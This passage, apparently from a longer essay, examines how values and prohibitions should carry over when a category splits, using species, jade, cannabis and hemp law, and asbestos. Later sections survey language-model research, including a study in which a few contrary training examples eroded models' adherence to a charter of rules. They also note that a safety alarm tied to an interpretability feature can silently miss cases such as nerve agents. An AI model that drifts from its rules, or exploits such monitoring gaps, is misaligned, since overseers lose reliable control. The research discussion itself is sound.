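The cost figure is only a rough guide because it relies on an average cost per species. Using that average applies the copy option to budgets, because it assigns each daughter species the same cost as its parent. Sometimes that will be nearly right, for example if the daughters live in different countries and face different threats. But if they live in the same forest, one reserve may protect both.

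Re-deriving doesn't fully solve the problem either. Under one of IUCN's criteria, a species with fewer than 10,000 mature individuals can qualify as Vulnerable if it is also declining fast enough. A declining species with 12,000 doesn't meet that threshold, but if taxonomists divide it into two species of 6,000, both do, even though nothing has happened to the animals. IUCN has applied its criteria correctly, but the thresholds concern the size of a class, so the result depends on how finely taxonomists divide the classes.

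Later work supports both sides. In *Ungulate Taxonomy* (2011), Colin Groves and Peter Grubb recognised 279 species in the cattle and antelope family, compared with 143 in a standard list from 2005. Critics objected that many of the new species rested on thin evidence. But in *Increasing numbers of bird species result from taxonomic progress, not taxonomic inflation* (2009), George Sangster examined decades of proposed changes to bird classification and concluded that new data and the use of several kinds of evidence explained the increase better than a change of species concept did.

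Taxonomic change seems to affect protection less than the critics feared. Morrison and colleagues reviewed the literature in *The impact of taxonomic change on conservation* (2009) and found no consistent effect, although splitting may tend to increase protection. They also found that a name change may matter least when the animal is popular.

The new giraffe species partly fit the description of inflation, since they consist of animals already known. But the change rests on more than a new definition. Researchers have gathered genetic samples from more than 2,000 giraffes, according to TRT World, and IFAW says the four lineages have rarely interbred over hundreds of thousands of years. Some taxonomists still dispute the number of species. Someone who values separate evolutionary lineages has learned that there are more of them to lose, and can reasonably raise the total value they place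 on giraffes. The finding gives no such reason to a person who values having tall spotted animals on the savannah.

### Do people's values for the parts add up?

We could try to settle the matter by asking people what each subclass is worth to them, but their answers may be inconsistent. Economists often ask people how much they would pay to protect something, a method called *contingent valuation*. The amounts people give for the parts often bear no sensible relation to the amount they give for the whole.

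Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch reported an example in *Valuing public goods* (1992). In a telephone survey in the Vancouver area, they asked one group how much they would pay for better environmental services, a broad package that included disaster preparation. The median answer was $50. When the same people then said how much of this should go to rescue equipment and trained staff, one part of disaster preparation, the median was $1. A separate group, asked only about the rescue equipment and staff, gave a median answer of $25.

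In *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation* (1993), William Desvousges and colleagues told three groups that covering waste-oil ponds would prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds a year. The groups offered to pay an average of $80, $78 and $88. Ten separate offers to save 20,000 birds would add up to $780, but people offered only $88 to save all 200,000 together. But the survey also described the deaths as a percentage of all the birds, and these percentages were small in all three versions, so people may have thought they were answering nearly the same question.

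The amounts people will pay for the parts of something can also reasonably add up to more than they will pay for the whole. Someone who has already paid to save one lake may not want to pay as much for a second one nearby, and she has less money left. But this doesn't seem to explain every case. In *Does Part-Whole Bias Exist?* (1997), Ian Bateman and colleagues used real money and vouchers for parts of a restaurant meal. The amounts for the parts still added up to more than the amount for the whole, even though a main course and a dessert are poor substitutes for each other.

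Asking the valuer about each subclass separately can mislead. If someone asks the collector what she would give to keep nephrite in the world, and a week later asks the same about jadeite, she may say 100 both times. Her answers would seem to support copying the value of the whole class to each subclass, but she might also have said 100 for green jadeite alone, or for every ornamental stone on Earth.

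Asking about the whole first isn't neutral either. The people in Vancouver who started with the broad package gave the rescue equipment $1, which isn't obviously closer than $25 to its real value to them. It would be more useful to show the collector the alternatives and ask her to choose between them. For example, would she let jadeite disappear to save the last lapis lazuli, and would her answer change if nephrite had already gone?

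## Is the rule safer for prohibitions than for goals?

Often nobody can ask the valuer to make such a choice. The members of Congress who banned marijuana in 1937 couldn't tell judges in 1975 what they thought of a newly recognised species of cannabis, and the judges had to rule anyway. Anyone in that position may leave out a subclass that has the ground of the value, or include one that lacks it. The union rule never leaves a subclass out, so it does best when leaving one out would be much worse than wrongly including one. That is probably more common with prohibitions than with goals, but it depends on how harmful each mistake would be in the particular case.

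### How sure do we need to be?

Let q be the chance that the valuer's reason covers the new subclass. Let B be the gain from including the subclass if the reason does cover it, and C the loss from including it if the reason doesn't. On average, including it is worth qB − (1 − q)C, which is positive when:

$$q > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

Doctors have a version of this formula for deciding whether to treat a patient when no further test is available. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who recommended treatment when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease, and H is how much it harms one who doesn't. If we write C for H, the two formulas are the same.

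Suppose a town has banned a pesticide for poisoning wells, and chemists then find that it is two compounds. The town knows that one of them poisons wells but isn't sure about the other. If the second compound is also poisonous, keeping it under the ban prevents harm worth 100. If it is harmless, the ban costs farmers 5, because they buy a slightly more expensive substitute. The town should ban both if q, the probability that the second compound is poisonous, is above 5/105, or about 5%.

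Suppose a collector who has owned only jadeite sends an agent to buy jade. If she would love nephrite, she gains 10 by telling him to buy that too. If she wouldn't, she loses 30, because he will spend money on it that could have bought jadeite. She should include nephrite only if q, the probability that she would love it, is above 30/40, or 75%.

| Chance that the reason covers the subclass (q) | Average result of including it in the ban | Average result of including it in the goal |
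|---|---|---|
| 1% | −3.95 | −29.6 |
| 25% | 21.25 | −20 |
| 50% | 47.5 | −10 |
| 75% | 73.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 89.5 | 6 |

The union rule includes the subclass in every row. This is a mistake in only the first row for the ban, and a small one, but it is a mistake in the first three rows for the goal. These figures are only illustrative, and a ban with a B of 10 and a C of 30 would reverse the comparison.

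Still, there are reasons to expect bans to have lower thresholds. When one thing is banned, people can usually do something else, whereas pursuing a goal takes time and money. People also respond to where the line is. If a goal includes a cheap but worthless subclass, agents buy more of it, as the collector's agent did with jadeite, which raises C. People switch to a harmful subclass that a ban omits, which raises B. Finally, a ban doesn't need precise values. If two poisons are both bad enough to ban, it doesn't matter much that one is three times as bad as the other, but a buyer choosing between two stones needs to know how they compare.

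Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula works only if the probabilities and the values are independent. The town would break this condition if it cut B from 100 to 50 because it was only half sure that the second compound was poisonous. Since q already includes that doubt, cutting B would count it twice and raise the threshold from about 5% to 9%.

### Did a ban on *Cannabis sativa* cover other species?

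Federal law in the United States defined marijuana as parts of the plant *Cannabis sativa L.* In the 1970s, several defendants argued that cannabis was more than one species and that Congress had banned only *sativa*. In *United States v. Rothberg* (1972), in a federal trial court in New York, the defendants said that what they had imported from Afghanistan was *Cannabis indica*. In *American law and the species problem in Cannabis*, the botanist Ernest Small (1975) treats the number of species as a scientific question and the meaning of the legal term as a semantic one.

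In *United States of America v. Steve A. Walton* (1975), Steve Walton admitted selling at least two pounds of marijuana to undercover police but argued that it wasn't necessarily *sativa*. His expert testified that some botanists recognised four other species. Chief Judge Bazelon of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, assumed without deciding that there was more than one species and still upheld the conviction.

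Bazelon's main reason was that Walton's expert conceded that every species contains tetrahydrocannabinol (THC), the compound that makes people high. Congress had banned marijuana because of that high, and Bazelon thought it "manifestly unreasonable" to suppose Congress meant to ban the high from one species but not the others. He also pointed out that no reliable laboratory test could tell the species apart. The police couldn't prove which species a defendant had sold unless they had the growing plant, and ordinary citizens couldn't tell which species they were forbidden to possess.

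Bazelon then looked at what Congress had believed. The definition came from a 1937 tax law, and he found no testimony to Congress that marijuana was more than one species. The experts in Rothberg's case agreed that most botanists in 1937 thought it was one species. Some experts already disagreed, but Bazelon held that Congress's intent depended on what it knew, not on what it could have known.

This is a clearer example of a concept split than the history of jade, because the legislators thought they were dealing with one thing. The court reached the same result as the union rule, but it did so because the reason for the ban applied to every species. If botanists had discovered a species of cannabis with no THC, the union rule would have extended the ban to it, but Bazelon's argument would have given no reason to ban it.

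In the threshold, q was close to 1 because every species contains THC. B was very large because, without a test, exempting one species would have made the ban on the others almost impossible to enforce.

C can also be large in criminal law, because it includes sending people to prison for something the legislature never meant to ban. Courts therefore resolve ambiguities in a criminal statute in favour of the accused, a principle called *strict construction*. When there is real doubt, this principle leaves the subclass out, which is the opposite of the union rule. It persuaded a few trial judges. In *United States v. Lewallen* (1974), a judge in Wisconsin accepted the species defence although he knew that at least three appeals courts had rejected it. Bazelon replied that the principle applies only to ambiguous statutes, and that this statute wasn't ambiguous. In *U.S. v. Spann* (1975), another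 appeals court noted that two federal trial courts had accepted the defence but that the federal appeals courts had uniformly rejected it.

### What the broad ban did to hemp

Dividing cannabis by species was not much use for deciding what to ban, because hemp and marijuana belong to the same species. Regulators distinguish them by how much THC they contain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Statutory Definition of Hemp and Implications for Agricultural Policy* (2026), federal law generally treated all cannabis as marijuana from 1970 to 2018 and put it in Schedule I, the strictest category of controlled drugs. In 2014 Congress let research institutions and state agriculture departments grow hemp for research. The 2018 Farm Bill removed hemp from the definition of marijuana, so authorised farmers could grow and sell it.

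So for decades a ban meant to stop people getting high also covered a crop that contained too little THC to be useful for that. The resulting loss is hard to estimate. Larkin (2026), in *Congress Fixed the Hemp Loophole. Now It Should Leave That Fix Alone*, notes that in 2025 American farmers harvested 16,880 acres of floral hemp, the kind grown for its active compounds, out of about 874 million acres of farmland. This suggests that American agriculture as a whole lost very little from the ban, though the figure leaves out hemp grown for fibre or grain, and the ban could still have mattered a great deal to a farmer who wanted to grow hemp. Much of the loss was also avoidable once laboratories could measure THC, because Congress could then have banned some cannabis without banning all of it.

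The 2018 exemption went wrong in the other direction. It defined hemp as cannabis, including all of the plant's derivatives, with no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC, the main intoxicating form, by dry weight. It set no limit on related compounds such as delta-8 THC, which is also intoxicating. Hemp contains very little delta-8, but manufacturers can make it from cannabidiol (CBD), another compound in the plant. They were soon selling delta-8 gummies and vapes as legal hemp.

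If we apply the union rule to "hemp", every kind of hemp product keeps hemp's legal status, including the gummies, but if we apply it to "intoxicating cannabis", the same gummies stay banned. The rule produces the cautious result only when we apply it to the prohibited class, because applying it to an exemption extends a permission to things the people who granted it may never have considered.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, was less willing than Bazelon to rely on what Congress had probably meant. In a passage Larkin quotes, its judges wrote that if Congress had accidentally legalised delta-8 vaping products, "then it is for Congress to fix its mistake." The wording of the two laws may explain the difference. Bazelon was interpreting an old plant name that everyone had thought covered all marijuana, while the 2018 definition named one form of THC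 and omitted the others.

Congress did change the definition, in a law enacted on 12 November 2025. The new limit of 0.3% applies to total THC, and each container of a finished product can hold no more than 0.4 milligrams of THC and compounds with similar effects. The law also excludes compounds that the plant can't produce, and those that it can produce but that were made outside it. These changes were due to take effect a year later, but in September 2026 Congress postponed most of them to 11 December.

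| Period | What federal law treats as marijuana |
|---|---|
| 1970 to 2018 | Cannabis generally, including hemp |
| From the 2018 Farm Bill | Cannabis with more than 0.3% delta-9 THC |
| From 12 November 2026 | Also hemp products containing compounds that the plant can't produce |
| From 11 December 2026, unless Congress acts | Also cannabis with more than 0.3% total THC, products with compounds made outside the plant, and finished products above 0.4 milligrams |

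On 3 December 2026, Congress still hadn't decided whether to delay or change the remaining limits, according to WFSU's *Retailers and Florida lawmakers are watching Congress as hemp drink restrictions near* (2026). Drinks commonly contain 5 milligrams of THC, more than twelve times the new limit. CBS News' *Federal hemp THC ban looms as Congress returns for the last* reports that Senators Amy Klobuchar and Tim Sheehy have instead proposed regulating such products and banning sales to people under 21. Klobuchar predicts that the ban would create a black market. Larkin, who wants Congress to keep the new limits, points out that poison centres handled 10,434 cases of delta-8 exposure from 2021 to 2025, nearly half of them accidental exposures of children.

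Even the part that is already in force is hard to apply. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration until February 2026 to list the compounds that cannabis can naturally produce. National Law Review's *Some Hemp Is Now Illegal, the Feds Just Won't Tell Us Which* (2026) reports that the list was nine months overdue when the first restriction took effect, although the delay doesn't necessarily prevent enforcement. This resembles Bazelon's worry about species that citizens couldn't tell apart. A narrower ban spares more of the harmless products, but only if sellers can find out which products it covers.

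### Asbestos and the fibres outside the list

A prohibited class can include things that don't cause the harm, such as hemp. With asbestos, some of the harm came from minerals outside the prohibited class.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (2024) describes asbestos as a "generic commercial designation" for a group of silicate mineral fibres. Its 1986 definition covers six: chrysotile, which is a serpentine mineral, and the amphiboles crocidolite, amosite, anthophyllite, tremolite and actinolite. Companies were already mining all six as asbestos when officials first wrote the rules.

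Under the union rule, regulators should regulate all six types of asbestos fibre, and that seems right. In the executive summary of its risk evaluation, EPA (2024) links asbestos to the lung disease asbestosis, to mesothelioma (a cancer of the tissue lining many internal organs), and to lung, ovarian and laryngeal cancers. Researchers still disagree about how dangerous the types are relative to one another, but a regulator can restrict all six without settling that, as long as each is dangerous enough.

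EPA at first limited its recent evaluation to chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still import, process or distribute in the United States. This resembles the rival rule under which only the typical subclass keeps the value. EPA also considered only ongoing uses, which left out asbestos already installed in floors, ceilings and pipe insulation. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit ruled that EPA shouldn't have excluded these older uses, and EPA covered them in a second part of the evaluation, along with the other types of fibre.

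The list covers only the *asbestiform* varieties of these minerals, which form long, thin, separable fibres. Damour found that the composition of nephrite was closest to tremolite, so a ban on tremolite in every form might have covered half the pieces in the collector's cabinet.

In 1999 the EPA sent an emergency team to Libby, Montana, after reports of asbestos in vermiculite, a mineral mined nearby. Miners and millers there had developed asbestos-related diseases. But the fibres were mainly two amphiboles, winchite and richterite, and Lowers, Wilson and colleagues (2012) note in *Preparation and Characterization of "Libby Amphibole" Toxicological Testing Material* that neither is among the six regulated asbestos minerals. For toxicology studies, they made a mixture that matched the amphibole in the mine as closely as possible. By weight, 90% of it came from a sample that was primarily winchite,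 and only 5% from one that was primarily tremolite, which is regulated.

Meeker, Lowers and Brownfield add in *Asbestos from Libby Montana* that most approved asbestos tests also excluded fibrous amphiboles outside the six. A laboratory could therefore follow an approved method and fail to count most of the dangerous fibres.

Whether the Libby fibres were outside the old class depends partly on how mineralogists name minerals. Earlier mineralogists had called the fibres "soda tremolite", which sounds like a kind of tremolite. In *Amphibole Asbestos From Libby, Montana*, Wylie and Verkouteren explain that changing names, natural variation and uncertainty about the iron in the samples led people to classify the same material differently. Applying the union rule to "tremolite" would have given different results under the older and newer names, although the name made no difference to how dangerous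 the fibres were.

EPA eventually considered the Libby fibres alongside the six listed types in its *Risk Evaluation for Asbestos Part 2*, released in November 2024. Evaluating a fibre's risks does not add it to the legal definition, but the agency did look beyond its own list.

Erionite is further outside the class. It is a zeolite, a mineral that forms when water alters volcanic glass, and mineralogists wouldn't call it a variety of any of the six. *Asbestos and Other Hazardous Fibrous Minerals* describes it as a more potent carcinogen than asbestos, but one that industry has seldom used. *Current Research and Opportunities to Address Environmental Asbestos Exposures* links it to mesothelioma deaths in Turkish villages and notes that it is also present on roads in North Dakota.

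The union rule can't cover erionite because it extends a value only to subclasses of the old class. The six minerals are on the list because companies sold them as asbestos, so a fibre that nobody sold could not be listed, however dangerous it was.

Looking for the reason behind the ban works better. *Global geological occurrence and character of the carcinogenic zeolite mineral, erionite* attributes the mineral's toxicity mainly to its shape, and finds that inhaling its fibres has effects similar to those of asbestos. If we ban asbestos because people can inhale its fibres and develop cancer, the same reason applies to erionite. The threshold formula can also handle this case, with q as the chance that the reason covers a new candidate, whether or not it belonged to the old class.

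But regulators can't just ban every mineral fibre, because researchers are still working out which physical and chemical properties cause disease. A broad ban would probably cover some harmless fibres, so regulators would still need to estimate q and C for the doubtful ones.

### When caution becomes expensive

Small losses from a ban can add up if officials extend it to enough things. In the pesticide example, banning a compound with a 1% chance of being poisonous loses 3.95 on average. Banning 50 such compounds would lose the town nearly 200. These losses would be harder to notice than a poisoned well, since each farmer would only see that another product had become unavailable.

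Bans can also last longer than expected. Suppose a ban costs 5 a year and might prevent a single disaster worth 100. If it lasts one year, the threshold is about 5%. If it lasts 48 years, as the general ban on hemp did from 1970 to 2018, the cost C is 240 and the threshold rises to 71%. If the ban instead prevents harm worth 100 every year, the benefit B grows too and the threshold stays at 5%. So a temporary ban can be a sensible precaution even when a permanent one isn't, provided that someone reviews it later.

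Some rules that look like prohibitions also require people to spend money. A country that adds a species to its protected list may only have to forbid hunting it, or it may have to pay for reserves and wardens. Asbestos rules include both kinds of requirement. Forbidding builders to sand a particular fibre costs little if they can work around it, but the EPA has also required American school districts since the 1980s to inspect their buildings, draw up management plans and deal with any asbestos they find.

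Suppose a school district can pay for one more day of inspection. Spending it on a fibre that everyone knows is dangerous would prevent harm worth 60. Spending it on a newly recognised fibre would prevent harm worth 100 if that fibre is dangerous and nothing if it isn't. Switching to the new fibre therefore gains 40 if it is dangerous and loses 60 if it isn't, so the district should switch only if q is above 60%. This threshold is much closer to the one for the collector's goal than to the one for the town's ban.

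Removing more asbestos can make people less safe. The EPA found that asbestos in building materials poses no risk as long as nobody disturbs it, and that cutting or demolishing those materials can release fibres. If officials extended the duty of removal to every fibre that might count as asbestos, workers might have to tear out ceilings that would be safer left alone.

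## What do trained AI models do when a category they use is divided?

Judge Bazelon could explain why every species of cannabis should count as marijuana under a 1937 statute by asking what Congress had believed. By contrast, a language model that learns that something it favours is really two things may keep buying or recommending it without anyone having decided which of the two the preference should cover. To test this, researchers could train a model to prefer a coarse category, teach it that the category contains two distinct kinds, and measure its preference for each.

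Nobody seems to have published an experiment that divides a category a trained model uses, though several studies from 2025 and 2026 come near it. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes one model trained to support teams from coastal American states and another trained to support southern teams. Their political answers didn't shift in the expected liberal and conservative directions, so a trained preference needn't spread to everything people associate with it. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) varies the domain but not the categories. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) deals with a concept that could mean several things. It gives each model one of five accounts of what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights or a single running instance. But each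 model learns which account to adopt, so the design can't show which one it would have chosen.

Research on agents with long-term memory is also related. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) proposes a way to track a user's changing preferences, but it does not examine a divided category. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or concern about cost, and tested the models in 105 scenarios where those traits were irrelevant. The memories worsened the models' tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. The models over-extended the traits to situations where they didn't apply, rather than to a new subclass.

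### The missing experiment

Models' training data already describes jade as two minerals, so the experiment needs an invented stone. Suppose a stone called tavel turns out to be two minerals, ostrin and pellar.

1. Researchers train a model on several thousand purchases in which a buyer picks tavel over other invented stones, even at a somewhat higher price. The catalogue describes some pieces as fibrous and others as grainy, but never suggests that these are two kinds.
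2. They train it on neutral documents, such as textbook pages and news reports, which explain that fibrous tavel is ostrin and grainy tavel is pellar. The documents praise neither.
3. They offer the model ostrin or a third stone at various prices, and then do the same with pellar. The largest premium it will pay for each kind is the measure of its preference.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) studies the method in the second step, which implants facts by training on synthetic documents. Explaining the split in the prompt would take less work, but *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that when someone argues with them, models given a fact in the prompt hold it less firmly than models trained on 10,000 documents about that single fact.

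The experiment also needs controls. Models have preferences before anyone trains them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that one small model's baseline preference was 1.3% for owls and 9.5% for cats. So the researchers should measure the premiums before training and swap the names "ostrin" and "pellar" in half the runs. They should also test with new prompts and check that the model isn't just naming tavel whatever the question, as *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) does for animals. They should train one copy of the model on the preference and then on unrelated documents, in case further training weakens the preference by itself. Another copy should learn about the split before it gets the preference. This would let the researchers observe a model's answer to a version of Yudkowsky's question about what you would have valued if you had always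 known.

The wording of the preference also matters. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses sentences such as "Ducks lay eggs", which is true even though only a subclass of ducks lays eggs. "I like tavel" may allow exceptions in the same way, so a model that drops pellar might be reading the sentence correctly. Some runs should therefore use "I like all tavel".

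In the table, the buyer always wants tough stones. The researchers could distinguish the union rule from two of its rivals by varying the purchases and the buyer's reasons.

| What the model learns | Union rule | Typical subclass only | Purpose decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the purchases are ostrin, and both kinds are tough | Equal premiums | No prediction | Equal premiums |
| 90% of the purchases are ostrin, and both kinds are tough | Equal premiums | Ostrin only | Equal premiums |
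| Half the purchases are ostrin, and pellar turns out to be brittle | Equal premiums | No prediction | Ostrin only |

Even if a model pays equal premiums, as the union rule prescribes, it may not have extended a value to both kinds of stone. It would also pay the same for both if it couldn't tell fibrous stones from grainy ones. The researchers should therefore ask it to sort some stones. If it sorts them correctly and still pays the same for each kind, it draws the distinction and values both.

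Training may also have favoured one part from the start. The model might have learned to like fibrous stones, which happened to be tavel, and its preference for ostrin would then predate its knowledge of the split. The researchers could detect this by offering it stones that are described but not named before the second step. If it already pays more for the fibrous ones, it learned only a name for what it already liked from the documents. Without that earlier measurement, the model would appear to have chosen ostrin after learning of the split.

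### Training data that fit two motives

The closest existing experimental design concerns motives. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. They first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice of crew, and tested them on assignments in which the two motives led to different choices.

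The earlier reading decided the outcome. The charter version of the largest model in the study followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit version chose profit 92% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the charter version followed the charter only 13% of the time. Replacing assignments with ones that favoured the charter over profit reduced the profit version's rate of choosing profit to 46%.

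If every piece in the training data were ostrin, "value all tavel" and "value ostrin" would likewise both fit every purchase. If preferences for stones behave like these motives, background documents could shift a model towards either one, and a few purchases in which the buyer passes over pellar could shift it towards "value ostrin". A developer who saw equal premiums for ostrin and pellar in one training run would then have little reason to expect them in the next.

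Baines and colleagues also found that the original and contaminated charter models endorsed the charter at roughly equal rates in conversation, but the contaminated model abandoned it more readily as following it became more expensive. Researchers therefore need to watch what a model buys at more than one price, rather than rely on asking whether it likes both kinds of tavel.

Another of their tests bears on whether writing the union rule into a model's training documents would be enough. The documents covered all seven clauses of the charter, but the later training examples used only five. Adherence to the other two clauses was 53% in the largest model trained on the charter, compared with 19% without that training. In a smaller model, it was 37% compared with 26%. By analogy, documents that tell a model to value both kinds of stone may only partly work if the examples show it choosing one.

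### Does a property of birds reach penguins?

We don't have a test of preferences, but we can look at what models do with facts. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) told four models that a category had a made-up property, such as that birds are "daxable", and asked whether something else had it. A model got an item right if it favoured "yes" for members of the category and "no" for everything else. The four models got between 79% and 90% right.

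But the models were more likely to say yes for typical members. The study builds on an older finding that people extend a new property of birds to robins more readily than to penguins, though they agree that both are birds. The models' tendency to say yes correlated with how similar the member was to the category. The correlation was 0.59 to 0.68 when similarity was based on human judgments, and 0.26 to 0.42 when it was based on how people use the words. On average, the models still leaned towards yes for the less similar members.

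If models treated a value like a made-up property, their behaviour would fall between the union rule and the rule that only the typical subclass keeps the value. Both subclasses would inherit the value, but the unusual one less reliably. This comparison needs caution, because a lower probability for "penguins are daxable" indicates lower confidence in a fact, which isn't the same as valuing penguins less.

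Similarity could also lead a model to extend a value to things outside the category. On the measure based on human judgments, a bee scores 0.92 for similarity to birds and a penguin only 0.82. The models mostly did not extend properties to similar outsiders. But when Rodriguez and colleagues located the part of each model's activity that carried the judgment, they found that it responded to similarity as well as to membership. They trained an intervention on that activity, and its accuracy fell from 80–85% to 63–67% when they tested it on dissimilar members and similar outsiders. A model that seems to use the category "tavel" may therefore be relying partly on resemblance to the tavel it has seen.

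In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) studied how this habit develops. They invented eight things with nonsense names, grouped them by shared properties, and mixed sentences about them into the ordinary training text of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The text never named the groups. When the models learned further properties of individual things, they became more likely to give a thing a property learned about its closest relative than one learned about a more distant relative. This difference disappeared when the researchers left out the shared properties.

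So a model that had only encountered ostrin might well extend what it learned to pellar, provided its training text described the two alike. The union rule's result would then come from how the text grouped the stones. In these experiments, larger models extended properties less than smaller ones trained on the same amount of text, perhaps because they could memorise each fact separately. We can't assume that today's much larger models would extend a preference more widely.

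Sobotka and colleagues also regrouped the same eight things after a model had learned the first grouping. The old pattern faded with further training, but the model learned the new one less well than a model that had never seen the old one. A grouping that appeared only in the prompt took effect faster, and after a few examples it outweighed the one from training. An agent that reads about a split in its prompt might therefore immediately start treating the two kinds differently, then go back to treating them alike when the prompt is gone.

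### Do properties follow a change of category?

In *TAXI*, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) tested three methods of editing a model's knowledge of categories. For example, they tried to make Llama-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, treat a pitbull as a kind of cat, then asked it multiple-choice questions about a pitbull's properties. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the new statement, ROME changes selected weights directly, and the simplest method puts "Imagine that a pitbull was a kind of cat" in the prompt. The benchmark has 976 such edits. Nineteen people answered similar questions.

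| | Fine-tuning | ROME | Prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the new category | 98% | 78% | 100% | Not tested |
| Right about properties that should change | 23% | 43% | 47% | 86% |
| Right about properties that should stay | 73% | 76% | 91% | 91% |

Guessing would score about 25% in the lower two rows, so fine-tuning taught the model to repeat that a pitbull is a cat but almost nothing about what follows from that. The typicality of the animal or object made little difference, though edits to atypical ones spread slightly better.

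These edits move one thing into another category, while a concept split divides a category. But they suggest how a model could appear to follow the union rule. Before any editing, Llama-2 was already right about 78% of the properties that should stay, so it could do well on them by not changing. Similarly, if it kept paying a premium for both ostrin and pellar after reading about the split, it may just not have changed its behavior in response. This would be a practical problem in the middle row of the table, where a model learns that pellar is brittle. Its preference for pellar should then weaken, but it might repeat the fact and keep buying the stone.

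Newer studies use RippleEdits, a benchmark that changes one fact and checks related ones. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that typical editing methods correctly update about 63% of the facts that should change but also disturb about 65% of those that shouldn't.

On 100 edits in *SUIT* (2025), three editing methods got only 19% to 26% of the logical consequences right, but two of them always carried the edit over to another name for the same subject. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates the name test with the musician Prince. If an edit gives him a new sibling, the model should give the same answer when someone uses his full name. A model may therefore cope well with a new name for a valued thing but badly with the discovery that one name covered two things with different properties.

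### Is a finer dictionary a change in the model?

Researchers who look inside models sometimes see what seems to be a concept splitting. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or *feature*, ideally corresponds to one concept, and only a few should be active at once. Researchers train the dictionary by minimising:

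$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda S$$

Here x is the model's activity, x̂ is the dictionary's reconstruction of it, and S is a penalty, weighted by λ, that grows as more features are active. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the first term is directly tied to the model's behaviour. Researchers add the penalty because they want a short description.

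*Feature splitting* occurs when several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace a single feature from a smaller one. For example, a feature for punctuation marks might split into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, although the model itself may use the general category. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines the broad feature as approximately the union of the narrow ones, which barely overlap.

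In *feature absorption*, a general feature remains but stops responding to some of the cases it should cover. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a dictionary with one feature for India and another for Asia except India. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, includes a proof that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without making the reconstruction worse.

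A small calculation shows why. Suppose a model represents any jade by a direction w₁, and adds a second direction w₂ when the jade is jadeite. The two directions have length 1 and are at right angles. A dictionary with the features w₁ and w₂ needs both of them to describe jadeite. Another dictionary could keep w₁ for nephrite and have a single feature, also of length 1, that points halfway between the two directions:

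$$w_1 + w_2 = \sqrt{2}\left(\frac{w_1 + w_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Both dictionaries reproduce the activity exactly. If the penalty is the sum of the feature activations, it is 2 for jadeite in the first dictionary and about 1.41 in the second, so training will favour the second. That dictionary's "jade" feature does not activate for jadeite, although the model still represents jadeite as jade.

The model in this example still has the same weights and would buy the same stones. The analyst has only replaced one description of its activity with another. The survey reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, which rise as dictionaries get wider and sparser. *C²R* (2026) proposes a different training penalty to limit both splitting and absorption. If changing the dictionary or its penalty can change the number of features, that number alone doesn't show how many concepts the model has.

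Researchers can test whether the model itself has changed by applying the same analysis at two stages of training. Sobotka and colleagues did this by clustering the model's activity. In one of their models, the clustering recovered the whole invented family tree after training but not before, which is evidence of new distinctions in the model.

When an analyst finds two features where there used to be one, the union rule may apply to a developer who has attached something to the old feature, but it doesn't apply to the model. Suppose the developer set an alarm on a feature for dangerous chemicals, then switched to a larger dictionary. If the feature has split into five narrower ones, he should put the alarm on all five, since together they cover what the old one did. But if other features have absorbed some of the chemicals, he may find a feature that still looks right and not notice that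 it doesn't activate for nerve agents. He needs a complete list of subclasses before he can apply the rule, and the dictionary's labels may not provide one.

### Dividing a label in a working classifier

In *Let's Split Up*, Liu and Doughty (2026) divided categories more literally, in working models that classify short videos of actions. Each category in these models has a list of numbers, its *weights*, that determines how strongly a video counts as an example of it. The task was to replace a coarse category such as "pushing" with finer ones such as "pushing left to right", without showing the model any new videos.

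Their method gives each new subclass the weights of its parent and then adds a modifier:

$$w_{\text{subclass}} = w_{\text{parent}} + v_{\text{modifier}}$$

The modifier comes from distinctions the classifier already makes between other categories. If it has separate categories for throwing something left to right and right to left, the difference between them can help divide the category for pushing.

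If each subclass received only the parent's weights, the split would work like the union rule, which gives every subclass the parent's value. But all the subclasses would then score the same on every video, and the classifier couldn't tell them apart. The modifiers, which the subclasses don't inherit from the parent, make the split useful by giving them different scores. With the modifiers, accuracy on the new subclasses ranged from 19% to 46% across four sets of videos, while accuracy on all the other categories stayed at about 98% to 99% of its former level.

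The method sometimes failed when the network had never encoded the relevant difference, such as whether an object is "deflected". The same applies to preferences. If a model can't distinguish fibrous stones from grainy ones, telling it that one kind is worth more won't help until it has learned to recognise that kind.

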